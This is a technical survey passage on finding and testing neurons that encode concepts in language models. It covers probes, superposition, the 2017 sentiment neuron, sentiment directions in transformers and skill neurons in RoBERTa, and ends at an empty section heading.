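# Finding and Training Neurons That Encode Task-Specific Concepts in Language Models

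## What it means for a neuron to encode a concept

A concept neuron is a single unit in a neural network whose output seems to track one property of the input that people can name. In a language model, a network that predicts text, that property might be positive sentiment, a complaint about price, or a loop in a piece of code. Researchers were looking for such units before the current generation of models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 examined the units of early text-processing networks by hand and found that some tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

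A neuron that stands for one concept is useful because a person can watch it to see whether the concept is present, or change its value to change what the model writes. As an invented example, neuron P is a unit in a model trained on restaurant reviews, with a high output on "Forty dollars for a burger" and a low one on "The waiter was lovely". The claim that neuron P encodes complaints about price can mean several different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

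### From text to activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each token then becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind modern large language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector for "bat" can change if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. A feed-forward network, also called an MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total at that position, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. BERT, an older transformer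 that researchers still often study, fills in a blanked-out token instead. The numbers computed between input and output are called hidden activations.

Recurrent networks, which came before transformers, process text one piece at a time and update a single hidden state vector at each step. A neuron in such a network is one entry of that vector. The network in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) had 4,096 neurons, one of which tracked sentiment.

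In a transformer, the neurons sit in the middle of the feed-forward network, which computes

f(xK + b₁)V + b₂

Here x is the vector at one position, K and V are matrices of learned weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of learned constants. The function f acts on each number separately. In the original transformer it was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron has one column of K and one row of V. To get neuron P's activation, the network multiplies x entry by entry with P's column, adds up the products, adds P's constant and applies f. It then multiplies P's row by the activation and adds the result to the output. The column determines which patterns in x raise the activation, and the row determines what a high activation adds to the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls the column the neuron's key and the row its value. Some newer models, such as Llama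 3, use a gated version in which the activation is a product of two terms, but each neuron still outputs one number and has its own row of V.

A neuron has one activation value per token. A review has many tokens, so scoring the whole review requires choosing a way to combine these values. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) takes the average over all tokens, while other studies take the maximum.

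Not everyone uses the word "neuron" this way. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) counts any single dimension of any component's output as a neuron. By that definition, the output of one layer of BERT's base version has 768 neurons, and the hidden part of its feed-forward network has 3,072. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for places where the architecture makes individual dimensions special. The hidden units qualify because the function f acts on them one by one. The residual stream doesn't, because in principle one could multiply its vectors by an invertible matrix, reverse the change in the weights that come next, and have a model that behaves identically but whose individual dimensions mean something different.

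In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that account for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects. The sets they found among the hidden units were about a hundred times smaller than those among the dimensions of the feed-forward network's output. Because the two differ this much, it is safest to use "neuron" only for a hidden unit and to call the other an output dimension.

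### Finding neurons and training them

In most of this research, a concept is a property of text that people can name and label. Barez and colleagues define it more broadly, as any reusable unit of information, and point out that networks may contain concepts that people have no words for. A search that starts from human labels will miss those concepts.

In such a search, researchers choose a concept, such as complaints about price, and then look for matching neurons. They collect reviews, label each by whether it contains such a complaint, run them all through the model, and rank the neurons by how well their activations separate the two groups. The simplest ranking compared in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) uses each neuron's average activation on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it.

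The other direction is from a neuron to a description. A researcher takes neuron P, finds the texts on which its activation is highest, and describes what they have in common. People used to write these descriptions by hand, but more recently other language models have written them, as GPT-4 did for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. This requires no list of concepts, but the description can only reflect the texts in the collection. If the collection contains only restaurant reviews, the researcher won't find out that P also activates strongly on tax law.

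Both directions start from a finished model, but neurons can also be trained for concepts from the outset. This involves choosing a list of concepts, adding a layer with one unit for each, and training every unit to match human labels for its concept. In this design, called a concept bottleneck, predictions must pass through the labelled units. Each unit's intended concept is then known, though the unit may not match it on new text. Barez and colleagues also note that accuracy suffers when the list leaves out something the task needs, and that designs that let extra information through the layer recover the accuracy but make the layer harder to interpret.

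Precision and coverage measure how well a neuron matches its concept, however the neuron was obtained. Suppose that 160 of 1,000 test reviews complain about price, and that P's activation exceeds some threshold on 150 reviews, of which 120 complain about price. Its precision, the share of activating reviews that contain the concept, is 120/150, or 80%. Its coverage, the share of reviews with the concept that activate it, is 120/160, or 75%. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, a neuron that activated on only one of the 160 price complaints and on no other reviews would have 100% precision but coverage below 1%.

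### Linear probes and their penalties

A linear probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that considers all the neurons at once, whereas ranking them one at a time ignores how they work together. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the concept is present. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples without changing the model. Neurons with large weights are candidates for encoding the concept.

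With thousands of neurons and a limited number of labelled texts, many different sets of weights fit about equally well. A penalty on the weights determines which set training finds. The L1 penalty adds λ·Σ|θ| to the prediction error and the L2 penalty adds λ·Σθ², where θ stands for the weights and λ for the strength of the penalty. Under L1, the pressure on a weight stays the same however small the weight gets, so weights that contribute little go to zero. Under L2, the pressure fades as the weight shrinks, so weights become small without reaching zero. L2 also favours spreading weight across several neurons, because it penalises one weight of 1 twice as much as two weights of 0.5, while L1 penalises them equally.

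Suppose the activations of neuron P and its neighbour Q correlate at 0.95. P correlates with the price-complaint label at 0.60 and Q at 0.58. The table gives the weights for a probe on these two neurons alone, with all variables standardized and half the mean squared error as the prediction error. Real probes usually use logistic loss, but this version can be solved by hand.

| Penalty added to the error | Weight on P | Weight on Q | Correlation of the probe's score with the label |
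|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| L1: 0.3·(\|θP\| + \|θQ\|) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| L2: 0.25·(θP² + θQ²) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

The three probes predict equally well, but someone reading the L1 weights will report one price neuron, while someone reading the L2 weights will report two. If a new sample of reviews put Q at 0.60 and P at 0.58, the L1 probe would select Q and drop P, while the L2 weights would barely change. In the limiting case of k identical inputs, L2 gives each one 1/k of the weight it would get alone, as *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* explains for genetic markers.

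L1 is therefore useful for making a short list of neurons, but a neuron's absence from the list is poor evidence that it lacks the information. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) ranks neurons by the size of their L1 weights, among other methods. A common compromise is the elastic net, which adds the L1 and L2 penalties together.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

P's precision was 80%, so 30 of the reviews that activated it did not complain about price. Suppose most of these are sarcastic remarks about something else ("Oh great, another candle"). P would then be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to concepts with no obvious connection. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the activation affect the model's behaviour for both concepts.

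One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose the activations of P and another neuron, R, are (1, 0) for a price complaint, (0, 1) for a complaint about slow delivery, and (0.7, 0.7) for sarcasm. The two neurons then represent three concepts, and both are polysemantic. Later parts of the network can still detect sarcasm by computing 0.7 times P plus 0.7 times R, which gives 0.98 for sarcasm and 0.7 for either complaint alone, so a cut-off of 0.85 separates them. But a review that complains about both price and delivery without sarcasm produces (1, 1), which gives 1.4 and is wrongly classified as sarcastic. This interference does little harm as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

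Elhage and colleagues observed this in very small networks they trained. Given five features to store in two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important ones when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Spaces with more dimensions have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

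Many papers imply more certainty than there is about how much of this carries over to large language models. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) presents polysemantic neurons as a consequence of superposition. Barez and colleagues call superposition in large models a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature. In practice, researchers have responded by looking for directions instead of neurons, mainly with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite activations in terms of a much larger set of learned features. Research on individual neurons continues, though. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that did about as well as those features, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026)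 continues this line of work.

### Detection, localization and causation

In its weakest sense, "P encodes complaints about price" is a detection claim, meaning that P's activation predicts whether a text complains about price. Testing this requires labelled texts that were not used to choose P or its threshold, a sensible baseline, and some awkward cases. With the figures above, P classifies 93% of reviews correctly, while answering "no complaint" every time scores 84%. If P has a high activation on an awkward case such as "I found forty dollars on the floor", it may be detecting sums of money. For a probe with many inputs, a standard check is to train a second probe on random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

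A localization claim is stronger because it means that the model holds the concept in P specifically, and not in some other neuron that would serve as well. High accuracy cannot establish this, since other neurons might be just as accurate. Fan and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize parts of speech from BERT's activations. Accuracy was 0.95 with the 30 neurons that the best method selected, 0.81 with 30 random neurons, and 0.92 with 100 random neurons. So P has to outperform both random neurons and its closest rivals, and the search should find it again on new data. A further test is to remove P from the probe's inputs and train again. With Q still available, accuracy would hardly fall, which would undermine the localization claim for P alone but not the detection claim.

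The causal claim is that changing P changes the model's output in the way the concept implies, which can be tested by intervening while the model runs. Ablation switches P off, either by setting its activation to zero, which removes its row of V from the sum, or by setting it to its average over many texts. Setting it to zero is simpler, but P may never be zero in normal use, and the unusual value may itself cause the damage. Steering sets P's activation high, or multiplies it, to test whether the model starts to complain about price. In both cases, the same intervention on randomly chosen neurons should have much less effect, and unrelated abilities should survive, because steering that makes the model write worse about every topic is no evidence that P encodes price.

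Steering and ablation can also give different results. Steering P may work because an extreme value forces the output, even though P contributes little at its usual values. Ablating P may have no effect because Q carries the same information, so a null result does not prove that the model does not use P.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) searched 9,216 output dimensions of BERT for those that distinguish AI-written text from human writing. For each of six AI text generators, an L1 probe repeatedly selected between 45 and 62 dimensions. A probe on those alone was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for the full set, which is solid evidence that the selected dimensions detect AI-written text. But replacing them with their averages left the accuracy of a separate L2 probe, trained on all 9,216 dimensions, largely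 intact. The information was therefore available elsewhere too, and the evidence that it is localized in the selected dimensions is weak.

To test causation, Blicharz and Grunwald copied the selected values from the activations of AI-written texts into those of human-written ones. This flipped the L2 probe's classification 10 to 16 times as often as copying random sets of the same size. The absolute rates were low, at 1.23% against 0.08% for GPT-4's texts and at most 8.15% for any generator. The copying changed the probe's input after BERT had run, so the test did not involve BERT's own output, a prediction of a masked token. The result shows that one linear classifier depends on dimensions that another linear classifier had selected on the same data, which is not very surprising.

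## The sentiment neuron in a model of product reviews

In April 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI reported that one unit in their language model tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They had not been looking for it. Their paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, mainly examined whether a network trained only to predict text learns anything useful for other tasks. Earlier networks of this kind had classified sentiment poorly. The three researchers suspected a mismatch in the data, because a prominent one had been trained on books and then tested on reviews of consumer goods.

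They therefore trained on more than 82 million reviews posted on Amazon between 1996 and 2014, about 38 billion bytes of text. (In plain English text, one byte is one character.) The network was a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. This is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of each entry of its state to keep or overwrite at each step. After every byte, it gave a probability for each possible next byte. One pass through the data took about a month on four graphics processors. The training used no sentiment labels.

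### How the unit turned up

To test the network on sentiment, Radford and colleagues ran each text through it, took the final state, squashed every entry to between -1 and 1, and trained a logistic regression classifier on those 4,096 numbers. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was 91.8% accurate. The previous record, from an ensemble of 30 models, was 90.2%. According to OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed only 11 labelled sentences to match one earlier network trained on all 6,920.

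The classifier had an L1 penalty and used surprisingly few of the units. One of those units tracked sentiment by itself.

The clearest evidence came from film reviews on IMDB. A histogram of the unit's final values has two well-separated peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred that almost all the sentiment information in the model is in this one unit. The best system of the time, which also learned from labelled reviews, reached 94.09%.

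The unit's value changes as the network processes a review, with big jumps at words like "best" and "horrendous". It also changes at the ends of phrases. In a sentence ending "got lost in the film", OpenAI observed a drop after "lost" and a larger one at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral.

Radford and colleagues said it was an open question why the network stores sentiment in one unit rather than spreading it over thousands, but they offered two guesses. The first is that sentiment helps to predict the next byte of a review, so it is worth tracking. The second is that an LSTM's gates act on each unit of the state separately, which may favour giving a concept its own unit.

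### Generating reviews with the unit held fixed

The network can also write reviews by sampling one byte at a time from its own predictions. Radford and colleagues generated reviews while holding the sentiment unit at +1 or -1 at every step. The results included phrases such as "Best hammock ever!" at +1 and "A waste of time and money" at -1.

Not every sample matched the sentiment the neuron was set to produce. One of the five negative samples in the paper begins "Great little item" and then complains mildly about attaching it to a crib. Another begins "great product but no seller" and later includes "Broken product". Radford and colleagues suggested that the training data might be responsible, because it had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They did not count how often the samples matched the intended sentiment, and they did not try setting other units for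 comparison, so the samples alone are weak evidence for a causal claim.

A later study found a smaller effect than the samples suggest. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, by Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), used a network of the same design, with 4,096 units. They gave it real reviews as prompts, generated 20,000 new reviews per dataset, and used a separate classifier to check whether each one matched its prompt's sentiment. Fixing the unit to match the prompt raised the share of matching reviews from 63.2% to 70.7% on Amazon, but made no clear difference on Yelp (71.0% without and 70.1% with, each give or take a little over one point). About three in ten reviews still had the wrong sentiment with the unit fixed. Using prompts makes this a harder test of the unit than generating reviews from nothing, because the prompt already carries some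 sentiment.

### Weaker results on Yelp

Radford and colleagues also had trouble classifying Yelp reviews. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and ten thousand times as many added only a little over one percentage point. With the full dataset, the model reached 95.22%, just below the 95.64% of a linear classifier whose only input is which short phrases occur in a review. The model scored higher on Yelp than on IMDB, but they were disappointed that a month of training gave it no advantage over the phrase-based classifier.

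"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" suggests that the network did less well on Yelp reviews partly because of their subject matter. People who review a restaurant write about hospitality, location and atmosphere, which hardly come up in product reviews. The paper also suggests that the final state may mostly reflect the last few sentences of a long review, and that a simple linear classifier may stop benefiting from more labels. These explanations are hard to separate because Yelp reviews differ from SST sentences in both subject and length. The test also used all 4,096 units, not the sentiment unit alone. But the network did even worse at judging how closely related two image captions are, and OpenAI's post reports that it struggles more the less a text resembles a review. Even IMDB is not very far from the training data, since Amazon sells films. The claim that the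 unit detects sentiment is therefore well supported for text that resembles Amazon reviews, but much less so for sentiment in general.

### Classifying sentiment without the unit

Two years later, Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest of Kira Systems, a Toronto software company, tested how much the unit contributed. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), they trained classifiers on all the units in OpenAI's released network, on the sentiment unit alone, and on all the units except the sentiment unit. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in per cent. The first three datasets consist of short texts, while IMDB reviews are about ten times as long.

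| Units available to the classifier | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on SST accuracy rose slightly. Using the unit alone lowered accuracy by about 3 points on each of the short datasets but only 0.8 on IMDB. OpenAI made its comparison on IMDB, where the drop was smallest. On SST, a classifier that uses only the sentiment unit makes 39% more errors than one that uses all the units.

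Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. Only about 2% of random sets of 100 from the 4,096 units would include the sentiment unit, so its presence can't explain the result.

This comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets 100 numbers with 100 fitted weights against one. If matching the sentiment unit takes around 100 ordinary units, the sentiment unit is very unusual. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network from scratch, a strongly predictive unit appeared again, though with positive and negative swapped, so the original was not an accident of a single training run. However, they also found that some other units come close to the sentiment unit's accuracy on their own, which weakens the case that it is unusual more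 than the 100-unit comparison does.

They also tested whether the final state depends too much on how a text ends. Adding the single word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence cut the accuracy of the classifier with all 4,096 units from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. Adding "Terrible" cut it to 72.16%. One extra word made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten cut accuracy to between 50% and 53%. When they averaged each unit over the whole text instead of taking its last value, the added words barely lowered accuracy on short texts, and accuracy on IMDB stayed near 90% or above even with ten. However, averaging lowered accuracy on short reviews without added words, to 88.03% on SST. So part of what looks like a property of the network results from reading its state at the last character.

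### Sufficient but not necessary

The two sets of results don't conflict. Call the sentiment label Y, the value of the sentiment unit U, and the values of the other 4,095 units R. U is sufficient for predicting Y if adding R barely helps:

accuracy(U) ≈ accuracy(U, R)

U is necessary if leaving it out clearly hurts:

accuracy(R) < accuracy(U, R)

Neither condition implies the other. If R contains a near copy of U, then U can be sufficient without being necessary. On IMDB, Donnelly and Roegiest report 91.46% for U, 91.77% for R and 92.28% for both together, so each is nearly sufficient and neither is necessary.

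OpenAI's statement that the unit "contains almost all of the sentiment signal" is about right for IMDB, but overstated for short reviews, if it means that predicting sentiment from this unit alone loses very little accuracy. It is wrong if it means that the rest of the network contains little sentiment information, because a classifier without the unit does better on all four datasets than the unit does alone. OpenAI's comparison of 92.30% with 92.88% could not have shown this, since both classifiers had access to the unit.

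Accuracy on a positive-or-negative label is also a crude measure of sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest looked at reviews that the classifiers got wrong with both ways of reading the state, and found that many were indirect, such as one that compares a film to several famous writers and directors thrown into a blender. The whole network seems not to capture the sentiment in these reviews, so it contains less sentiment information than a human reader would find.

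### What removing one unit can show

Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. They call this an ablation, but they did not switch the unit off in the running network. Their test shows that the information is available elsewhere, but not whether the network itself uses the unit to predict the next byte. Testing that would require ablating the unit in the running network, with other units as controls.

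Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that even ablating the neuron would be a weak test if other units carry the same information. Ablation also shows only how removing the neuron affects a network that had it throughout training, not whether the network needed to develop such a neuron.

This is a good defence of the causal claim against a null result. It does nothing for the localization claim, which redundancy undermines.

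The measured effect of removing a unit also depends on the metric. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that removing units that respond selectively to one class of image did no more harm than removing unselective ones. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued in response that individual units do matter for the accuracy of particular classes, even though overall accuracy barely changes. By analogy, switching off the sentiment unit might noticeably worsen predictions at the few points in a review where the next word depends on sentiment, but barely change the average over all bytes.

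To get around the limits of ablation, Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers with an extra term in the training objective that discouraged units from responding to just one class. This cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 in one network with no loss of accuracy, and raised accuracy by over two percentage points in another. Networks can evidently do without selective units, at least for classifying images, but these results don't show whether a language model that has already developed a sentiment unit relies on it.

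*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), by the same two researchers, proposes a more informative experiment that compares the damage from removing a single neuron with the damage from removing a direction that combines many neurons. If removing the direction does more damage, the network relies more on the distributed version of the concept.

### A sentiment direction in transformers

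Later research on sentiment in transformers has mostly looked at directions, which are lists of weights, one for each dimension of the residual stream. Multiplying each entry of a token's vector by its weight and adding up the results gives the token a sentiment score. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied two families of transformers, GPT-2 and Pythia. They applied five methods to a small set of positive and negative adjectives and found similar directions in GPT-2 small. None of these directions were sparse, meaning that none had most of its weight on a few dimensions.

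The causal evidence is better than for the 2017 unit because it includes random controls. Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from every token at every layer of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Accuracy on SST reviews that the model had classified correctly fell from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas still lowered accuracy by 18 points, so the model appears to gather the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it.

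As the previous section explained, the dimensions of the residual stream aren't neurons, so a sentiment direction spread over many dimensions isn't necessarily spread over many neurons. It would probably look spread out even if a single neuron had written it. There is less evidence about the neurons themselves. Tigges and colleagues compared the output weights of GPT-2 small's neurons with the sentiment direction and found that a minority aligned with it unusually strongly. The few they examined had narrow roles. For example, one activates on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another on "but" after "not bad". This suggests that many neurons each contribute a little to a shared score, and that no single neuron does the job of the 2017 unit.

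Even a single direction may be too simple a description of how models represent sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to help write positive and negative versions of 221 events in various tones and for various audiences, then ran them through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. The average difference between the models' representations of the positive and negative versions pointed in nearly the same direction for new events as for the events used to find it. But that direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared size of the difference within an individual pair. Some of the rest presumably reflects incidental wording, but some reflects tone or audience, which Du and colleagues could predict from it more accurately than chance.

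## Skill neurons found by prompt tuning in RoBERTa

A single neuron in a transformer can classify film reviews about as accurately as the 2017 sentiment unit if the model first receives a specially trained prompt. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, found such neurons in the base version of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 hidden neurons each (36,864 in total). They called the most predictive ones skill neurons because these seemed to encode the skill a task requires, such as telling positive sentences from negative ones. They also tested tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

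### Prompt tuning

Prompt tuning adapts a model to a task without changing any of its weights. It puts trainable vectors, called soft prompt tokens, in front of the text's own vectors instead of a prompt written in words. Wang and colleagues used 127 of them, containing about 97,500 trained numbers in total, compared with some 110 million frozen weights in RoBERTa. The model fills a masked position with a label word, such as "Positive" or "Negative", and training adjusts the vectors until it usually picks the right word.

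Attention in RoBERTa runs in both directions, so a neuron's activation at a prompt token can depend on the whole review. Wang and colleagues measured activations only at the prompt tokens. When they instead took each neuron's average or maximum activation over the words of the text, as earlier studies had, they found hardly any highly predictive neurons.

### The predictivity score

For each neuron and each prompt token, the average activation over all training texts serves as a baseline. On a new text, an activation above the baseline counts as a vote for label 1, and anything else as a vote for label 0. Acc is the share of validation texts on which the vote is right. Since a neuron that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right, the predictivity at that token is

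max(Acc, 1 − Acc)

A neuron's score for one trained prompt is its highest predictivity at any of the 127 tokens. Wang and colleagues trained five prompts per task, varying the random starting point and the order of the data, and averaged the neuron's five scores.

In an invented example, neuron N has a baseline of 0.20 at the fortieth prompt token. The validation set has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and N exceeds 0.20 on 60 of the positive ones and 430 of the negative ones. If activations above the baseline are read as "positive" and the rest as "negative", 60 positive and 70 negative reviews are classified correctly. Acc is therefore 130/1,000, or 13%, and N's predictivity at this token is 1 − Acc, or 87%. If no other token gives a higher figure, N scores 87% for this prompt. With scores of 90%, 85%, 88% and 90% for the other four prompts, its final predictivity is the average,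 88%.

A neuron's score can be based on a different token for each prompt, and even on the opposite direction of activation. N could have high activations on negative reviews with one prompt and on positive reviews with the next without lowering its final score. That is odd for a neuron that is supposed to represent one thing. Wang and colleagues report that predictivity is much lower if one averages over prompt tokens, or counts only neurons whose activation rises with label 1.

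Wang and colleagues split each three-class task into two binary tasks and ranked the neurons separately for each. In MNLI, the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" class), so the binary tasks were entailment against contradiction and neutral against everything else. To measure accuracy on the full task, they trained a logistic regression classifier on the activations of the top neuron from each ranking. They split TweetEval, which has positive, negative and neutral tweets, in the same way.

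### Results on seven tasks

The table gives accuracy in per cent. SST-2 (the two-class version of SST), IMDB and TweetEval are sentiment tasks. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. AG News and DBpedia are topic tasks, reduced here to two topics each, such as business and sport. The last two columns give the accuracy of the best neurons when the prompt consists of random vectors, first in the pretrained model and then in a model with random weights.

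| Task | Full prompt tuning | Best neurons | Best neurons, random prompt | Best neurons, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 |
| TweetEval | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 32.2 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 |
| AG News | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 |

On the five binary tasks, one neuron scores within half a point of the whole model with a tuned prompt. On TweetEval, the two neurons score 14 points lower than the model, so the results aren't comparable on all seven tasks, although Wang and colleagues describe them that way. The number of classes can't fully explain this gap, because MNLI also has three classes and its gap is only about two points.

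The shortfall may be worse than it looks. The random model's 48.3% on TweetEval had a standard deviation of 0.0 over five runs, which suggests that the classifier gave every tweet the same label, probably the most common one. If so, the two best neurons are less than eight points more accurate than always giving that label. The information does seem to be in the model's neurons, but spread across more than two. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept only the top 2% of neurons in the upper nine layers active, around 550, and fixed the rest at their baselines. Prompt tuning still reached 69.0% on TweetEval.

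### How well the best neuron would do by chance

Among 36,864 neurons, tried with 127 tokens and two directions each, some will look accurate by luck, especially if the validation set is small. A neuron whose votes are unrelated to the label is right on half the texts on average, with a standard deviation of 50/√n percentage points for n texts. For IMDB's validation set of 5,000 reviews, the standard deviation is 0.71 points.

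With one prompt token, the search makes 36,864 × 2 = 73,728 attempts. The highest of that many normal draws lies about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the best neuron would score about 50 + 4.3 × 0.71, or 53.1%, by chance. Using the best of 127 tokens raises the number of attempts to 9.4 million and the expected top score to 53.7%, if the tokens are independent. Averaging over five prompts lowers this score to as little as 52.6%, depending on how much a neuron's predictions change between prompts.

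The best skill neuron scored 92.0%, almost 60 standard deviations above a coin flip, so luck can't explain it. The skill neurons also scored far above the best neuron in a model with random weights, which is a tougher baseline. That neuron reached 58.0% on IMDB and 62.7% on AG News, presumably because even random weights pass on some information about which words a text contains.

However, luck could easily determine which of several good neurons ranks first. At an accuracy near 92%, the standard error on 5,000 reviews is about 0.4 points, and using five prompts doesn't reduce it much if all five are tested on the same reviews. The best of ten neurons with a true accuracy of 91.5% and independent errors would score about 92.1%. The 0.4-point lead over full prompt tuning on IMDB is therefore too small to show that the neuron is more accurate. More importantly, ranking first is poor evidence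 that the skill is localized in that particular neuron.

### Noise and related tasks

To test whether the model depends on skill neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the activations of more and more neurons, starting with the most predictive. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much faster than when they added noise to neurons in random order. This is decent evidence that the model uses the top-ranked neurons as a group. However, highly predictive neurons tend to be in the upper layers, while the random ones came from all layers, so a random sample with the same spread over layers would have been a fairer control.

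The choice of ranking matters. Wang and colleagues also ranked neurons by the selectivity index from the 2018 study of single directions in image classifiers. Like that study, they found that disturbing the top-ranked neurons did no more harm than disturbing random ones.

The rankings were also more alike for related tasks. Wang and colleagues compared them with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Correlations were clearly higher between two sentiment tasks, or two topic tasks, than between tasks of different types, and the difference grew towards the upper layers. In the noise test, adding noise to neurons in the order found for SST-2 or IMDB also hurt accuracy on TweetEval much more than adding it to random neurons.

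### Evidence that the neurons come from pretraining

Prompt tuning doesn't change the weights, so it can't create a neuron, but it could give an existing neuron a new function. The table's results for random prompts help show whether it did. On SST-2, the best neuron reached 78.1% with an untrained prompt, compared with 52.8% in the random model. For the topic tasks, an untrained prompt worked nearly as well as a trained one.

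The evidence is weaker for MNLI and TweetEval. An untrained prompt gave only 39.8% on MNLI and did no better than the random model on TweetEval. Most of a neuron's predictive power on these two tasks appears only after the prompt is tuned, at least when measured this way.

Wang and colleagues also adapted RoBERTa with adapters, which train small added layers, and with BitFit, which trains only the constants. Both methods keep the neurons' weights fixed. Under both, adding noise to the neurons that prompt tuning had identified again did more damage than adding noise to random ones. All three ways of adapting the model therefore rely on overlapping neurons, which they argue would be unlikely if the tuned prompt had given those neurons their role.

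### Whether predicting a label is encoding a concept

Two results count against the simplest alternative to "this neuron encodes sentiment", which is that the neuron only helps to write the word "Positive". First, the neurons' ranking hardly changed when Wang and colleagues replaced the label words with random ones (the average rank correlation was 0.87). Second, the ranking for AG News, which separates business from sport, did not closely resemble the ranking for SST-2, even though every binary task used "Positive" and "Negative" as its label words.

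Wang and colleagues also looked for words whose vectors resembled each top neuron's weights or that activated it strongly. For SST-2, the lists include "starters", "village" and "mafia", which have no obvious connection with praise. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron encodes a skill and isn't just reacting to keywords. The lists are equally consistent with a neuron that responds to an answer earlier layers have already computed. Attention may have brought a nearly finished answer to the prompt token before a late layer processes it, and any neuron in that layer that is sensitive to the answer will predict the label.

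That would still support the claim that the neuron and prompt together detect the concept. But the prompt was trained on the labels, so the combination is more like a supervised probe with 97,500 weights than like the 2017 unit, which was found in a model trained without sentiment labels. For SST-2, the fairest estimate of what the neuron detects without a trained prompt is the 78.1% from random prompts, or the 83.3% that Wang and colleagues got with a prompt written in ordinary words.

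The noise test doesn't fully support the causal claim either. It can show that a group of neurons matters for getting the answer right, but noise has no direction, so it can't show that a neuron stands for positive sentiment. That would require raising the neuron's activation and seeing more positive answers. For some of the tasks, it's also hard to say what the concept would be. "Contains the answer to the question" is a relation between two texts that the model has to work out, so "skill" is probably a better word than "concept".

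### Adversarial text and T5

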